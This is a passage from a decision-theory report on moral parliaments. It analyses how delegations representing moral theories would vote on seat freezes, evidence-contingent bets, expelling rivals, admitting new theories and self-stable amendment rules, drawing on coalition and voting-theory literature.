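| New evidence changes the agent's credences | Theories that made the evidence more likely | Theories that made it less likely |
| The delegates vote to move seats | Delegations on the winning side | Delegations on the losing side |
| An outsider edits the weights | Theories the outsider favours | The other theories, however many votes they have |

Delegates who are certain of their theories can all expect to gain seats from new evidence, as in the earlier vote on a freeze, and the expected gains can be large. The calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

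### A test that is right 80% of the time

Suppose the agent has 60% credence in theory X and 40% in theory Y. The parliament uses the proportional lottery without deals, so each delegation's influence equals its share of the seats. The agent can take a test, perhaps a course of reading, that points to the true theory 80% of the time, whichever theory is true.

The test points to X with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If it does, her credence in X rises to 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.86, by Bayes' rule. If it points to Y, her credence in X falls to 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.27. Her expected credence after the test is 0.6, the same as before. X's delegates, however, are certain of X, so they think the test will point to X with probability 0.8.

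| Who makes the forecast | Expected share for X | Expected share for Y |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| X's delegates | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Y's delegates | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The shares that the two delegations expect for themselves add up to 1.35, although there is only one parliament to divide.

*Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2020) proves that any informative evidence has this effect. Its example is an asset whose price depends on the market's probability that things are going well. The market expects the next quarterly report to leave that probability unchanged on average, but a trader who knows that things are going well expects it to rise, so she buys before the report comes out. Delegates likewise all expect the evidence to favour their own view, though at most one delegation can be right.

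The result can reverse when a delegation represents several versions of a theory. Hart and Rinott's illustration has three equally likely possibilities. Suppose these are a rival theory and two versions of the delegation's own, so the delegation starts with two thirds of the seats. Some evidence turns up with probability 3/8 if the rival is true, 3/4 if the first version is, and 1/2 if the second is. The delegation's share becomes 0.77 if the evidence turns up and 0.55 if it doesn't. A delegate who is certain of the first version expects a share of 0.71, but a delegate who is certain of the second expects 0.66, slightly less than the delegation has now. The second delegate might therefore vote to keep the evidence out while the first votes to let it in.

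### Who would vote for a freeze

As before, delegates who value every seat equally all vote against a freeze, which here would hold the seats at 60 and 40. But delegates who are at all averse to risk prefer the freeze if they forecast with the agent's credences, because the test then adds risk without changing their expected share.

If delegates forecast the test result by assuming their own theories are true, they have to be quite cautious to prefer the freeze. A delegate who values her share by its logarithm still wants the test. One who values a share s at −1/s is exactly indifferent to this test, and to any other that can't rule out her theory. She would accept 40% of the seats for certain in place of an even chance of 30% or 60%. More cautious delegates vote for the freeze. Such caution could come from the theory itself. If Y requires only that the agent spend at least a fifth of her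 budget on her family, the freeze guarantees this, whereas a test result in favour of X would cut Y's share to 14%.

The outcome also depends on the rule for ordinary decisions. Under simple majority, X's 60 delegates already decide everything, so the test can only take control away from them. They put their probability of keeping control after the test at 0.8, so they vote for the freeze. If amendments also need a simple majority, the freeze passes by 60 to 40.

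Delegates do better still if they can call the amendment vote after seeing the test result. Suppose the ordinary rule is the lottery but amendments need a simple majority. X's delegates can let the seats change if the test favours X and freeze them if it doesn't. By the agent's credences, X's expected share is then 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.6, or about 0.74, instead of 0.6. If the lottery also settles amendments and the side the test goes against can propose a freeze once, X's expected share is about 0.63. So a parliament that lets seats follow evidence has to fix that rule before the evidence arrives.

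### Bets between delegations

A delegation that opposes the freeze is in effect betting on the test. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies such bets for an agent that acts for several people with different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake whose colour they haven't seen. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27.

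Critch and Russell prove that if a robot's policy for serving two people can't be improved for one without hurting the other, it must shift the weight on each person's interests in proportion to how well that person's beliefs predicted what the robot saw. If the two people have the same beliefs, the weights never change.

In the test, a result in favour of X therefore multiplies X's weight of 0.6 by 0.8 and Y's weight of 0.4 by 0.2. X ends up with 0.48 out of 0.56, or 0.86, the same as Bayes' rule gave the agent. But the theorem's weights set how much each theory's score counts in a sum, and what that means for seats depends on how the delegates value them. Delegates who value shares by their logarithms would choose exactly the seats that follow the agent's credences. Delegates who value every seat equally would choose to give all the seats to whichever theory the test favours, because each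 delegation then expects a share of 0.8, compared with 0.74 for X and 0.61 for Y when seats follow the agent's credences.

All 100 delegates would therefore vote to replace seats that follow credence with a winner-takes-all test. Their unanimity shows only that both delegations are overconfident, and the agent has good reason to refuse. After a result in favour of Y, she would still have 27% credence in X, but X would have no seats and no influence on her later decisions.

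### Whether moral theories predict evidence about themselves

These bets work only if the delegations disagree about what the agent will learn, and it isn't obvious that moral theories support such predictions. Utilitarianism, for example, could be true even if nobody ever believed it, so it doesn't imply that the agent will find the arguments for it persuasive next year.

The prediction combines the theory with a belief about how people learn, such as the agent's belief that the test points to the truth 80% of the time. An agent without such a belief would have no reason to change her credences after the test, so a freeze would make no difference. A delegate who shares the agent's belief and is certain of X must assign probability 0.8 to a result in favour of X. The delegate's optimism therefore follows from that certainty, even if the theory contains no claims about evidence.

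A delegate could reject the agent's belief. Some utilitarians think that common intuitions against harming one person to save several are by-products of evolution, and a delegate who agreed might expect a test based on intuitions to go against her theory even if it were true. With two possible results, X's delegates expect to gain from the test only if they think it will favour X with probability above 0.56, the probability the agent assigns. If they put it at 0.3, they expect their share to fall from 0.6 to about 0.45, and they vote for the freeze. The designer has to decide whether delegates adopt all the agent's beliefs about moral learning or bring their own.

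Plant raises a related puzzle about a philanthropist with 40% credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60% in one that favours fighting poverty. She suspects that if she studied more moral philosophy, she would end up at 50% for each. The poverty theory's representatives would therefore oppose the study, and the AI safety theory's would support it (Plant's text has the two the wrong way round). Plant is unsure how they would settle this. One side might overpower the other, or each might spend its share of the time as it liked, so that the poverty side worked on poverty while the AI safety side studied philosophy.

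Part of the puzzle comes from the forecast, because if 50% were her average expectation, she should already be at 50%. She can coherently think it 80% likely that she will end at 50% only if she also thinks it 20% likely that she will become certain of the poverty theory. If each group of delegates assumes its own theory is true, the poverty delegates expect to go from 60% to about 67% and the AI safety delegates from 40% to 50%, so both support the study.

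Because committed sub-agents have nothing to learn, Plant suggests adding undecided ones, who would benefit from studying by forming a view. These would take seats from the theories, and they would have to compare the theories' scales to judge how much a better-informed decision was worth. He also reports a suggestion that committed sub-agents would seek non-moral information that wins others over. For example, Kira's Animal Welfare delegates would welcome proof that lentils are good for her, because it might win Human Welfare's 40 votes without changing how many seats any theory holds.

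### Seats that depend on other facts

Delegates can also make trades that depend on facts with no bearing on which theory is true. Suppose X is total utilitarianism, which values influence a hundred times more if the universe can support a vast future population, and Y is egoism, for which the size of the universe doesn't matter. The agent thinks a large and a small universe are equally likely. X's delegates offer 50 of their seats if the universe turns out to be small, in return for all 40 of Y's seats if it turns out to be large. Both delegations accept, because Y's delegates expect 45 seats instead of 40, and X's delegates get all 100 seats in the case that matters most to them.

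If the agent then learns that the universe is small, egoism has 90 seats, although her credence in it is still 40%. Evidence irrelevant to ethics has made her mostly selfish, because of a deal that made sense only while she didn't know the universe's size.

She could honour only the deals that the delegates would have made if they had known what she knows now. X's delegates would never have given up seats in a universe they knew to be small, so the seats would stay at 60 and 40. But this policy also rules out every such deal in advance, even though both delegations expected to gain from this one. The case for the policy is that she has to act on her present beliefs, and egoism has no claim on her because of a question she has already settled. The same reasoning applies if a delegation lends seats now in return for more later, and the agent loses confidence in its theory before the loan is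 due. If she cancels the repayment, delegations will be less willing to lend.

The agent also needs a way to combine new evidence with earlier amendments. Suppose the example parliament votes to change its seats from 55, 30 and 15 to 70, 20 and 10, and the agent's credences then move from 55%, 30% and 15% to 45%, 40% and 15%.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the seats to the new credences | 45 | 40 | 15 |
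| Add the change in credence to the seats | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Multiply the seats by the proportional change in credence, then rescale | 61 | 28 | 11 |

Addition can leave a delegation with a negative number of seats. If C had only 5 seats and the credence in C fell by 10 points, C would have −5. Multiplication avoids this and matches the shift in Critch and Russell's theorem, but C gains a seat even though the credence in C hasn't changed. Both methods preserve the advantage A won in the earlier vote. Only a reset makes seats match credences again, and A's delegates would oppose it because they would lose that advantage.

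### Votes on seats under a lottery

When delegates vote on seats directly, the winners of one vote have more seats in the next. Suppose a parliament has ten seats, and each vote moves one seat to the winning side. The proportional lottery decides each vote, so a theory with six seats wins the first with probability 0.6. If it wins, it has seven seats and wins the next vote with probability 0.7. The votes continue until one side has every seat.

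Let h(k) be the chance that a theory with k seats ends up with all ten. The chance before a vote must equal the average of the chances after it:

h(k) = (k ÷ 10) × h(k + 1) + ((10 − k) ÷ 10) × h(k − 1)

Rearranging this shows that the increase from h(k) to h(k + 1) is (10 − k) ÷ k times the previous increase. Starting from h(0) = 0, the increases are proportional to 1, 9, 36, 84, 126, 126, 84, 36, 9 and 1, which add up to 512. The first six add up to 382, so a theory with six seats ends up with all ten with probability 382/512, or about 75%.

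| Seats at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending with all ten | 0.2% | 2% | 9% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 91% | 98% | 99.8% |

When a theory starts with six seats, one side holds every seat after only about eight votes on average. A larger parliament makes the outcome more predictable but no fairer. With 100 seats and the same rule, a theory that starts with 60 takes them all with a probability of about 98%. If the other 85 seats voted together, a theory with 15 would have less than a one in a trillion chance of taking every seat.

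A single lottery over a permanent rule would at least give the 15 seats a 15% chance. Here the lottery protects minorities in each vote but not over the whole series, because each vote can change the odds in the next. New evidence doesn't have this effect, since it leaves the agent's expected credences unchanged. The first vote alone, by contrast, gives the theory with six seats an expected gain of 0.2 of a seat. If the agent reset the seats to match her credences after every vote, no theory could build up a lead.

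### Seats and power

Under the proportional lottery without deals, each seat gives a delegation a 1% chance of deciding, but under a voting threshold a delegation can gain seats without gaining power. A standard measure of power is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. A coalition wins if it has enough votes, and a delegation is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A delegation's index is the number of winning coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the total of these numbers for all delegations.

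With 45, 35 and 20 seats and a simple majority, any two delegations can win together. Each delegation is critical to two pairs, and none is critical to the coalition of all three, so each has an index of one third. With 55, 30 and 15 seats, A is critical to all four winning coalitions, including the one it forms alone, and the other delegations are critical to none.

| Seats (A, B, C) | Votes needed | Index for A | For B | For C |
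|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | 51 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 45, 35, 20 | 67 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 55, 30, 15 | 51 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 55, 30, 15 | 67 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

A two-thirds requirement helps C in the example parliament, but it leaves C with no power when A, B and C hold 45, 35 and 20 seats, because A and B can reach 67 seats together and neither can reach it with C alone. In each of the last two rows, B has no more power with 30 seats than C has with 15.

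Delegates who understand this won't fight equally hard for every seat. Under simple majority, taking four of A's 55 seats changes nothing. After the fifth, A can block motions but can't pass them alone, and its index falls to 60%. After the sixth, B and C can win without A, and all three indices are one third. Likewise, A's delegates would lose no power if evidence lowered the agent's credence in A from 90% to 55%, but they would lose two thirds of it if that credence then fell to 49%. Allocating seats in proportion to credence is therefore not enough to make influence proportional to credence, which is a further reason to prefer the lottery for ordinary decisions.

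The index treats every coalition as equally likely, whatever the delegations want. In the example parliament, B and C both prefer the compromise m to A's favourite, so they would vote together more often than the index allows for. The index measures what a delegation could do with its votes, and a delegation with little power may still get outcomes it likes.

### Edits from outside

An outside editor might be someone with access to the software that runs the parliament, or the agent herself. If Kira moves 20 seats from No Pork to Human Welfare because she wants the pork pie, she has edited the weights just as an intruder would.

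A delegate's certainty in her own theory gives her reason to be optimistic about evidence but not about an edit, because an edit doesn't depend on which theory is true. If all the delegates agree on what the editor is likely to do, their expected gains and losses add up to zero. The parliament could still approve an edit. In the example parliament, a motion to let an outsider make the three delegations equal would win the 45 votes of B and C. It would fail under simple majority and pass with probability 0.45 under the lottery.

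An outsider who can't change the seats directly can still influence the agent's credences. Suppose someone who favours X runs the 80% test up to ten times, stops as soon as it points to X, and reports only that result. If the agent takes it for a single test, her credence in X rises from 60% to 86%, and X's share of the seats rises with it. But even if Y were true, there would be about an 89% chance of getting at least one result for X in ten tries. An agent who knew about the repeated tests would raise her credence only to about 63%.

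Resetting the seats to match the agent's current credences undoes an edit to the seats, but if the credences themselves have been edited, the reset carries that edit into the seats. To undo an edit to her credences, the agent needs a record of her evidence and how she came by it, so that she can work them out again from the start.

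## Admitting and expelling theories

Someone who can edit the parliament's software can delete a delegation, and so can the other delegates if the rules let them vote on membership. Delegates may want to do this because it can increase their own influence. Suppose the proportional lottery without deals settles ordinary decisions, so that a delegation's influence equals its share of the seats. If A's and B's delegates expelled C from the example parliament, A's share would rise from 55% to about 65% and B's from 30% to about 35%. B's delegates might still hold back, because A could expel them next.

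The calculations for moral parliaments in this section are this report's own. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that the parliament uses this lottery, that delegates want the largest possible share of the seats, and that expelling a delegation abolishes its seats, so the others keep their relative sizes.

### Coalitions that can trust themselves

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models a society whose members each have a fixed amount of power, such as guns or votes. A group with enough power can remove everyone else for good, and those who remain divide a fixed resource in proportion to their power. They can't make binding promises to divide it differently or not to remove one another later. So each member wants to be in the final group, and wants that group to have as little total power as possible, because the member's own share is then larger.

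Write γ(X) for the total power of a group X. A coalition Y inside X is winning if γ(Y) > αγ(X), where α is 1/2 for a simple majority and higher for a supermajority. A mapping φ assigns to each group X the coalition, or coalitions, that could end up ruling it. Acemoglu and colleagues call a coalition X self-enforcing if X ∈ φ(X), which means that X selects itself. They impose four axioms on φ:

- Inclusion: φ(X) is never empty, and it contains only coalitions drawn from X, so nobody can join from outside.
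- Power: every coalition in φ(X) is winning within X.
- Enforcement: every coalition in φ(X) is self-enforcing.
- Group rationality: if Y is in φ(X), and Z is also winning within X and self-enforcing, then Z is missing from φ(X) exactly when γ(Y) < γ(Z).

The last axiom holds because any two winning coalitions have a member in common, and that member gets a larger share in the coalition with less power.

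Theorem 1 states that for any set of players, any powers and any α from 1/2 up to but not including 1, exactly one mapping φ satisfies these axioms. If no two coalitions have the same total power, φ(X) is always a single coalition. The theorem also shows how to find it. For a lone member, φ(X) = {X}. For a larger group,

φ(X) = argmin γ(A), over all A in M(X) ∪ {X}

M(X) = {Z ⊂ X, Z ≠ X : γ(Z) > αγ(X) and Z ∈ φ(Z)}

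The chosen coalition is the least powerful among the whole group and every smaller coalition that is both winning and self-enforcing. A group is therefore self-enforcing if and only if it contains no smaller coalition that is both winning and self-enforcing.

### Three delegations

Suppose delegations A, B and C hold 45, 35 and 20 seats, and a simple majority can expel. No delegation has a majority alone, but any two do. If A and B expelled C, A would have 45 of the remaining 80 seats and could then expel B. Similarly, A could expel C after the two had expelled B, and B could expel C after the two had expelled A. In each pair the smaller partner foresees this and refuses, so all three stay.

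One might expect a higher threshold to make C safer still, but it often does the opposite.

| Seats (A, B, C) | More than half needed | More than two thirds needed | More than 85% needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | all stay | A and B stay | all stay |
| 55, 30, 15 | A stays alone | A and B stay | all stay |

If A, B and C hold 45, 35 and 20 seats and expulsion requires two-thirds of the votes, A and B have enough votes to expel C. A would then hold only 56% of the remaining seats, which is too few to expel B, so B can safely help. C is secure if the threshold is too high for A and B to reach together. C would also be secure if expulsion needed only a simple majority, because A can't reach that alone, and B and C would each refuse to help A for fear of being expelled next. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a stricter requirement can shrink the ruling coalition, using an example with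 three members whose powers are 3, 4 and 5. All three stay under simple majority, but 3 and 4 can safely remove 5 when the threshold is between 4/7 and 7/12.

### Expelling the most probable theory

Now suppose that A, B, C and D hold 38, 29, 21 and 12 seats, and a simple majority can expel a delegation. No single delegation has a majority, and only two pairs do: A and B with 67 seats, and A and C with 59. Neither pair is self-enforcing, because A could then expel its partner. That leaves the groups of three, each of which is self-enforcing if its largest member has fewer seats than the other two combined.

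| Who stays | Total seats | Largest member against the other two | Self-enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 88 | 38 against 50 | yes |
| A, B, D | 79 | 38 against 41 | yes |
| A, C, D | 71 | 38 against 33 | no |
| B, C, D | 62 | 29 against 33 | yes |

The coalition of all four delegations is not self-enforcing, because it contains smaller coalitions that are. Of the three self-enforcing coalitions, the theorem selects the one with the fewest seats, which is made up of B, C and D. They expel A, the theory the agent thinks most likely to be true. B's share of the seats then rises from 29% to 47%, C's from 21% to 34% and D's from 12% to 19%.

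These seat numbers don't quite satisfy the condition for a single answer, because A and D together hold as many seats as B and C. The tie doesn't affect the result here, because neither pair is self-enforcing and the minimum is unique. Moving one seat from C to A breaks the tie and leads to the same expulsion.

Acemoglu and colleagues have a similar example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, where the three weaker members remove the strongest. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the members remove the weakest instead. Acemoglu and colleagues also model the process as a game in which randomly chosen members propose coalitions, those in the proposed coalition vote, and each removal leaves the survivors slightly worse off. Under their main equilibrium concept, the members reach the coalition given by the theorem in at most one round of removals. Farsighted delegates would therefore expel A in a single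 vote.

A's delegates could save themselves by giving up ten of their seats. The theories would then have 28, 29, 21 and 12 seats, so the coalition with the least power would be A, C and D, with 61, and B would be expelled instead. B's delegates could then save themselves by giving up two of their seats. Acemoglu and colleagues note that members may want to give up their guns for this reason. This is a poor property in a moral parliament, where seats are supposed to reflect how likely each theory is to be true.

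One limit on the result is that the delegates in the model have no existing compromise to lose. If all four had a working deal on an option worth 0.7 to each, B, C and D would have no reason to expel A and run a lottery worth 0.47, 0.34 and 0.19 to them respectively.

The second is that nobody can make a binding promise. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when some members can merge into a party that acts as one, the winning coalition with the least power takes over. If A, B and C have 45, 35 and 20 seats, that coalition is B and C, who together have 55 seats and would expel A. B would then have 64% of the seats and C 36%. An agent who enforces deals so that her delegates can keep a compromise also removes the distrust that was protecting A, so she has to refuse to enforce deals about expulsion.

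### Expulsion by lottery or by bargain

Distrust protects theories from expulsion less under the proportional lottery that Newberry and Ord favour. Suppose the lottery also decides expulsions, and A, B and C again hold 45, 35 and 20 seats. If A and B support a motion to expel C, it passes with probability 0.8. B would then hold 35 of 80 seats, giving it a 44% chance of surviving if a single ballot later decided whether A or B stayed. Since that is better than its present 35% share, B's delegates have reason to support the motion, although under simple majority expelling C would have let A expel B next.

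The answer for B's delegates changes if A controls the order of business. Suppose that after C is expelled, A and B take turns proposing to expel each other until a motion passes. If A goes first, B survives with probability 0.25, so B's delegates would do better to keep C.

The lottery also lets small delegations expel large ones. C's 20 delegates have a 20% chance of expelling both A and B on any attempt. Since expelled delegates cannot propose their own return, a parliament that keeps voting on such motions will eventually have only one delegation. The agent then follows that theory for the rest of her life, though perhaps she thinks it 80% likely to be false. The procedure sounds fair because, on a single ballot, each theory's chance of being the one left equals its share of the seats.

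Nash bargaining gives the opposite result if the present rules are the disagreement point, because no party accepts less than it gets under them. If the lottery without deals gives C 0.15, a new constitution without C must still give C at least 0.15. Leaving the lottery to A and B would give C nothing, so C's delegates can veto it. They could accept "always m", which is worth 0.7 to them and would make every delegation redundant.

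This protects C's payoff rather than its seats, and the protection is only as large as the payoff. Under simple majority, B and C get nothing, so they lose nothing by leaving and have no grounds for a veto.

The veto can also keep out new theories. Suppose the agent discovers a theory D and gives it 10% credence, reducing her credence in the others proportionally. Under the lottery without deals, the payoffs of A, B and C would fall from 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 to 0.495, 0.27 and 0.135. Any one of them can refuse to admit D, and D has no delegate in the bargain to offer something in return. They could still refuse if the agent gave D 90% credence.

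### Who gives up seats to a new theory

Taking seats from every theory in proportion to its current share follows what philosophers and economists call reverse Bayesianism, a proposal that the ratios between old probabilities stay the same when a new hypothesis is added. This seems right when the new theory is unlike any in the parliament, but wrong when it is a version of B that the agent had not distinguished before. In that case the obvious source of its 10 seats is B's 30.

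| Source of D's 10 seats | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All delegations, in proportion | 49.5 | 27 | 13.5 | 10 |
| B only | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| A only | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

Under simple majority, A's delegates would lose control in the first and last rows but keep it in the middle one. If the delegates decided where the seats came from, A's delegates would use their 55 votes to take them from B, whatever D's doctrine was.

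The proportional method also rewards a delegation for sponsoring its allies. Suppose B's delegates keep introducing the agent to slightly different versions of B, and she gives each one 10% credence, reducing her credence in all the other theories proportionally. After the first, B and its ally hold 37 seats. After four, B and its allies hold 54 and A has fallen to 36, although the agent has learned nothing that favours B over A. To prevent this, she has to identify which existing theories each new theory resembles and take its credence from them.

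### Copies of a theory

If the agent does divide B's credence among its versions, whether B gains from the division depends on the decision rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the weighted Nash solution passes the test of clone independence, which requires that dividing one theory into identical copies should change nothing. In the formula, B's gain has the exponent 0.30. If the agent splits B into copies with credences of 0.20 and 0.10, both copies have the same gain, g, and they contribute

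g^0.20 × g^0.10 = g^0.30

My Favourite Theory fails this test for the same reason that egoism beat ten versions of utilitarianism under it. The proportional lottery passes because a divided delegation casts as many ballots in total as before.

Passing the test doesn't protect a bargain whose disagreement point gives every theory the same share regardless of credence. Take the earlier budget, in which each of the three theories receives a fifth if talks fail and B ends up with 0.32. If B splits into two copies and each can claim a fifth, the disagreement shares use up 0.8 of the budget and leave only 0.2 to divide by credence. The copies end up with 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.46 between them, and A and C get less. Making the disagreement shares proportional to credence removes the problem.

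Splitting a theory into near-copies can also make it easier to expel a rival. When A, B and C had 45, 35 and 20 seats, C's delegates refused to help B expel A because B would have expelled them next. Suppose B splits into delegations of 18 and 17. Together with C's 20, they have 55 seats, and none of the three has a majority of those. If the three act independently, their coalition is self-enforcing and they can expel A. But near-copies want nearly the same decisions, so the two halves of B would have good reason to combine and expel C afterwards. C's delegates should therefore count them as one delegation with 35 seats and refuse to join. Splitting B helps it expel A only if the delegates, or the software, mistakenly treat near-copies as independent theories.

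### Newcomers who change the balance

A new theory that resembles none of the existing ones can still be useful to some delegations. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that under majority rule, adding or removing a single member always makes a self-enforcing coalition stop being self-enforcing. If a parliament of three theories with 45, 35 and 20 seats admits a fourth, D, at least one theory must then be expelled. Which theories are expelled depends on the agent's credence in D, which is taken here from the other three in proportion to their seats.

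| Credence in D | Who loses their seats after D arrives | Who gains from admitting D |
|---|---|---|
| below 9.1% | D | nobody |
| 9.1% to 13.0% | C | A and B |
| 13.0% to 31% | A | B and C |

If D enters with 10% of the seats, for example, the seats become 40.5, 31.5, 18 and 10. Without D, A and B could not trust each other enough to expel C. With D present, A would hold less than half of the 82 seats left after C's removal, and D's votes would protect B, so A and B can safely expel C. At 15%, D's votes would protect C from B in the same way, so B and C expel A. In both cases, the delegations that gain have enough votes to admit D, and they would do so whatever they thought of its doctrine.

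*Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) models a society that elects new members and never loses any. Any single member can admit a candidate, and the number of elections is fixed. Each member gains 1 for every period spent with a friend and loses slightly more than 1 for every period spent with an enemy. Even with these simple preferences, a member may put off admitting a friend who would then admit enemies.

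A member may also have reason to admit an enemy. In one of their examples, a founder has five friends, and each friend has a protégé whom the founder dislikes. Every protégé's only friend is P, and P's only friend is Q. There are four elections. If the founder admits only her five friends, they bring in their protégés at the second election. This is safe because the protégés will not admit P until the last election, for fear that P would bring in Q. If the founder also admits Q at the start, the protégés no longer have that reason to wait, and any who got in early would admit P at once. The five friends dislike P, so they keep their protégés out until the last election. Ignoring the slight extra weight on enemies, the founder's total rises from 4 to 11.

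This example is extreme because a single vote admits a candidate, so B's delegates could quickly fill a parliament with their allies. But delegates under any rule would have to judge a newcomer partly by its effect on everyone else's votes, and a founder who excluded every theory she found repugnant could end up worse off by her own standards.

*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts 2015) models a club whose members vote by majority on its size, with candidates joining in a fixed order. Those later in the order more strongly prefer a large club. Moral theories might fit this pattern if they differed only in how many kinds of animal they counted morally, from humans alone to every insect. Roberts proves that the member in the middle of the order gets her way at each vote, although each vote can change who is in the middle. The club grows or shrinks in one direction until it settles.

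The club may settle at a size that the middle member dislikes. In one of Roberts's examples, she wants the club to have one member fewer. If she voted for that, the new middle member would then cut it by two more. Her loss is the square of the distance from her preferred size, so she loses 1 in every period if the club stays as it is. If it shrinks, she loses nothing for one period and 4 in every period after that. She therefore votes to keep the extra member unless she values the next period less than a quarter as much as this one. For the same reason, a parliament could keep a theory that most of its delegates wanted to drop.

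Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, generalise this to constitutions. An arrangement can last even though a group with the power to change it would prefer another, because the other would not itself last. In their example, an absolutist elite and the middle class would both be better off under a constitutional monarchy, but the middle class would then move on to democracy, which the elite likes least. If absolutism, constitutional monarchy and democracy are worth 2, 3 and 1 per period to the elite, it refuses the reform whenever it values the next period more than half as much as the present one. A's 55 delegates are in the elite's position under simple majority. They would keep out a newcomer with 10% credence even if it proposed compromises that benefit every theory, because admitting it would leave them with 49.5 seats,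 too few to stop the others from changing the rules.

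## Writing an amendment rule that lasts

A's 55 delegates would keep a newcomer out because they foresee how the enlarged parliament would vote on its rules. Economists have also studied a simpler kind of durability, in which a voting rule is self-stable if no proposal to replace it would pass under the rule itself. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) introduced the idea for committees where each member has one vote. The calculations for moral parliaments below are this report's own unless a source is named.

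### Thresholds that survive their own vote

In Barbera and Jackson's model, n voters will face a choice between the status quo and a change. The voting rule is a number s, and the change wins if at least s voters support it. When the voters consider the rule, they don't yet know which side they will be on. Voter i knows only the probability pᵢ that she will want the change, and the voters' preferences are independent. She scores 1 if she gets the outcome she wants and 0 if she doesn't, so her expected score is

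Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × P(at least s − 1 others want the change) + (1 − pᵢ) × P(at most s − 1 others want the change)

The first term covers the case where she wants the change and at least s voters, including her, support it. The second covers the case where she opposes it and fewer than s of the others support it. A threshold s is self-stable if, for every other threshold, fewer than s voters strictly prefer that threshold to s.

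The voters' uncertainty about which side they will be on is essential. Suppose the threshold s is more than half and the voters already know their sides. If at least s of them want a change, it passes, and its opponents are too few to alter the rule. If fewer than s want it, they are too few to lower the threshold. Either way, a vote on the rule can't affect the outcome.

If all voters have the same probability of wanting change, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold (with an even number of voters, a threshold of exactly half is also self-stable). This holds even if each voter wants change only 1% of the time. For any uneven split of the votes, each voter is more likely to be in the larger group than in the smaller one, so she wants the larger group to win.

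Stability can disappear when voters differ in how likely they are to want change. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five voters each want change with probability 1/2, a fourth with probability 3/8 and a fifth with probability 3/16. The table's scores come from applying their formula to this example.

| Votes needed for change | Voters 1 to 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Who would replace the rule |
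|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.438 | 0.251 | everyone, with 2 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.605 | 0.465 | voters 4 and 5, with 3 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.717 | voters 1 to 3, with 2 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.684 | 0.824 | voters 1 to 4, with 3 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.821 | everyone, with 4 |

Whatever the threshold, enough voters want a different one to be able to change it. The committee would end up switching between thresholds of 2 and 3, although voters 1 to 3 are nearly indifferent between them.

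Barbera and Jackson's remedy is a separate rule for amendments. A constitution is then a pair (s, S), where s is the threshold for ordinary decisions and S is the threshold for changing s. It is self-stable if no alternative threshold has S or more voters who prefer it to s. In the example, a threshold of three survives if amendments need four votes, because only three voters want to lower it. Barbera and Jackson prove that two kinds of constitution are always self-stable. One uses simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for amendments. The other sets the ordinary threshold at the median of the voters' favourite thresholds and requires at least a simple majority to change it.

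The common combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for amendments has no such guarantee. Barbera and Jackson describe sixteen voters, five who want change 1% of the time and eleven who want it 99% of the time. The eleven would like to lower the ordinary threshold from 9 votes to 6, and they have the two-thirds majority needed to do it. Roughly, the combination survives if at least a third of the voters don't want to raise the ordinary threshold and at least a third don't want to lower it.

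Making the amendment rule easier to satisfy than the ordinary rule is a more obvious mistake, because a group too small to win an ordinary vote can then lower the ordinary threshold. In 2000, 53.4% of California voters did this with Proposition 39.

### Rules with vetoes and rules with dictators

Later work drops the assumption that every voter counts equally, which doesn't hold in a parliament with delegations of different sizes. Semih Koray, writing at about the same time as Barbera and Jackson, set a stricter test than theirs, which only requires the existing rule to avoid defeat. In Koray's test, voters rank the voting rules by the options those rules would select, and a rule passes if it selects itself. Suppose three theories have 40, 35 and 25 seats, and the delegates vote without negotiating. Plurality voting picks a, the favourite of the largest delegation. If the other 60 delegates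 prefer a compromise, m, they will vote to replace plurality with a rule that picks m, so plurality doesn't select itself. Koray showed that with at least three options and a wide enough range of possible preferences, dictatorships are the only rules that always pass, among those that favour no option in advance and respect unanimous wishes.

Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, apply the weaker test to voters with different weights. They find that only a few rules of a very particular form are self-stable, and suggest that this may be why societies tend to use more conservative rules for changing a voting rule. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, describes this form as one where some voters have a veto, the rest have equal weight, and a motion passes if every veto holder and a fixed number of the others support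 it.

Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *Minimal Stable Voting Rules*, considers any rule that one can write as a list of winning coalitions, and voters who want only power. He makes four assumptions about what such voters prefer:

- No rule is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone.
- Only a voter's position in the rule matters, not her name.
- A voter who can never make a difference is indifferent among all the rules that leave her in that position.
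- Every voter prefers making a difference sometimes to never making one.

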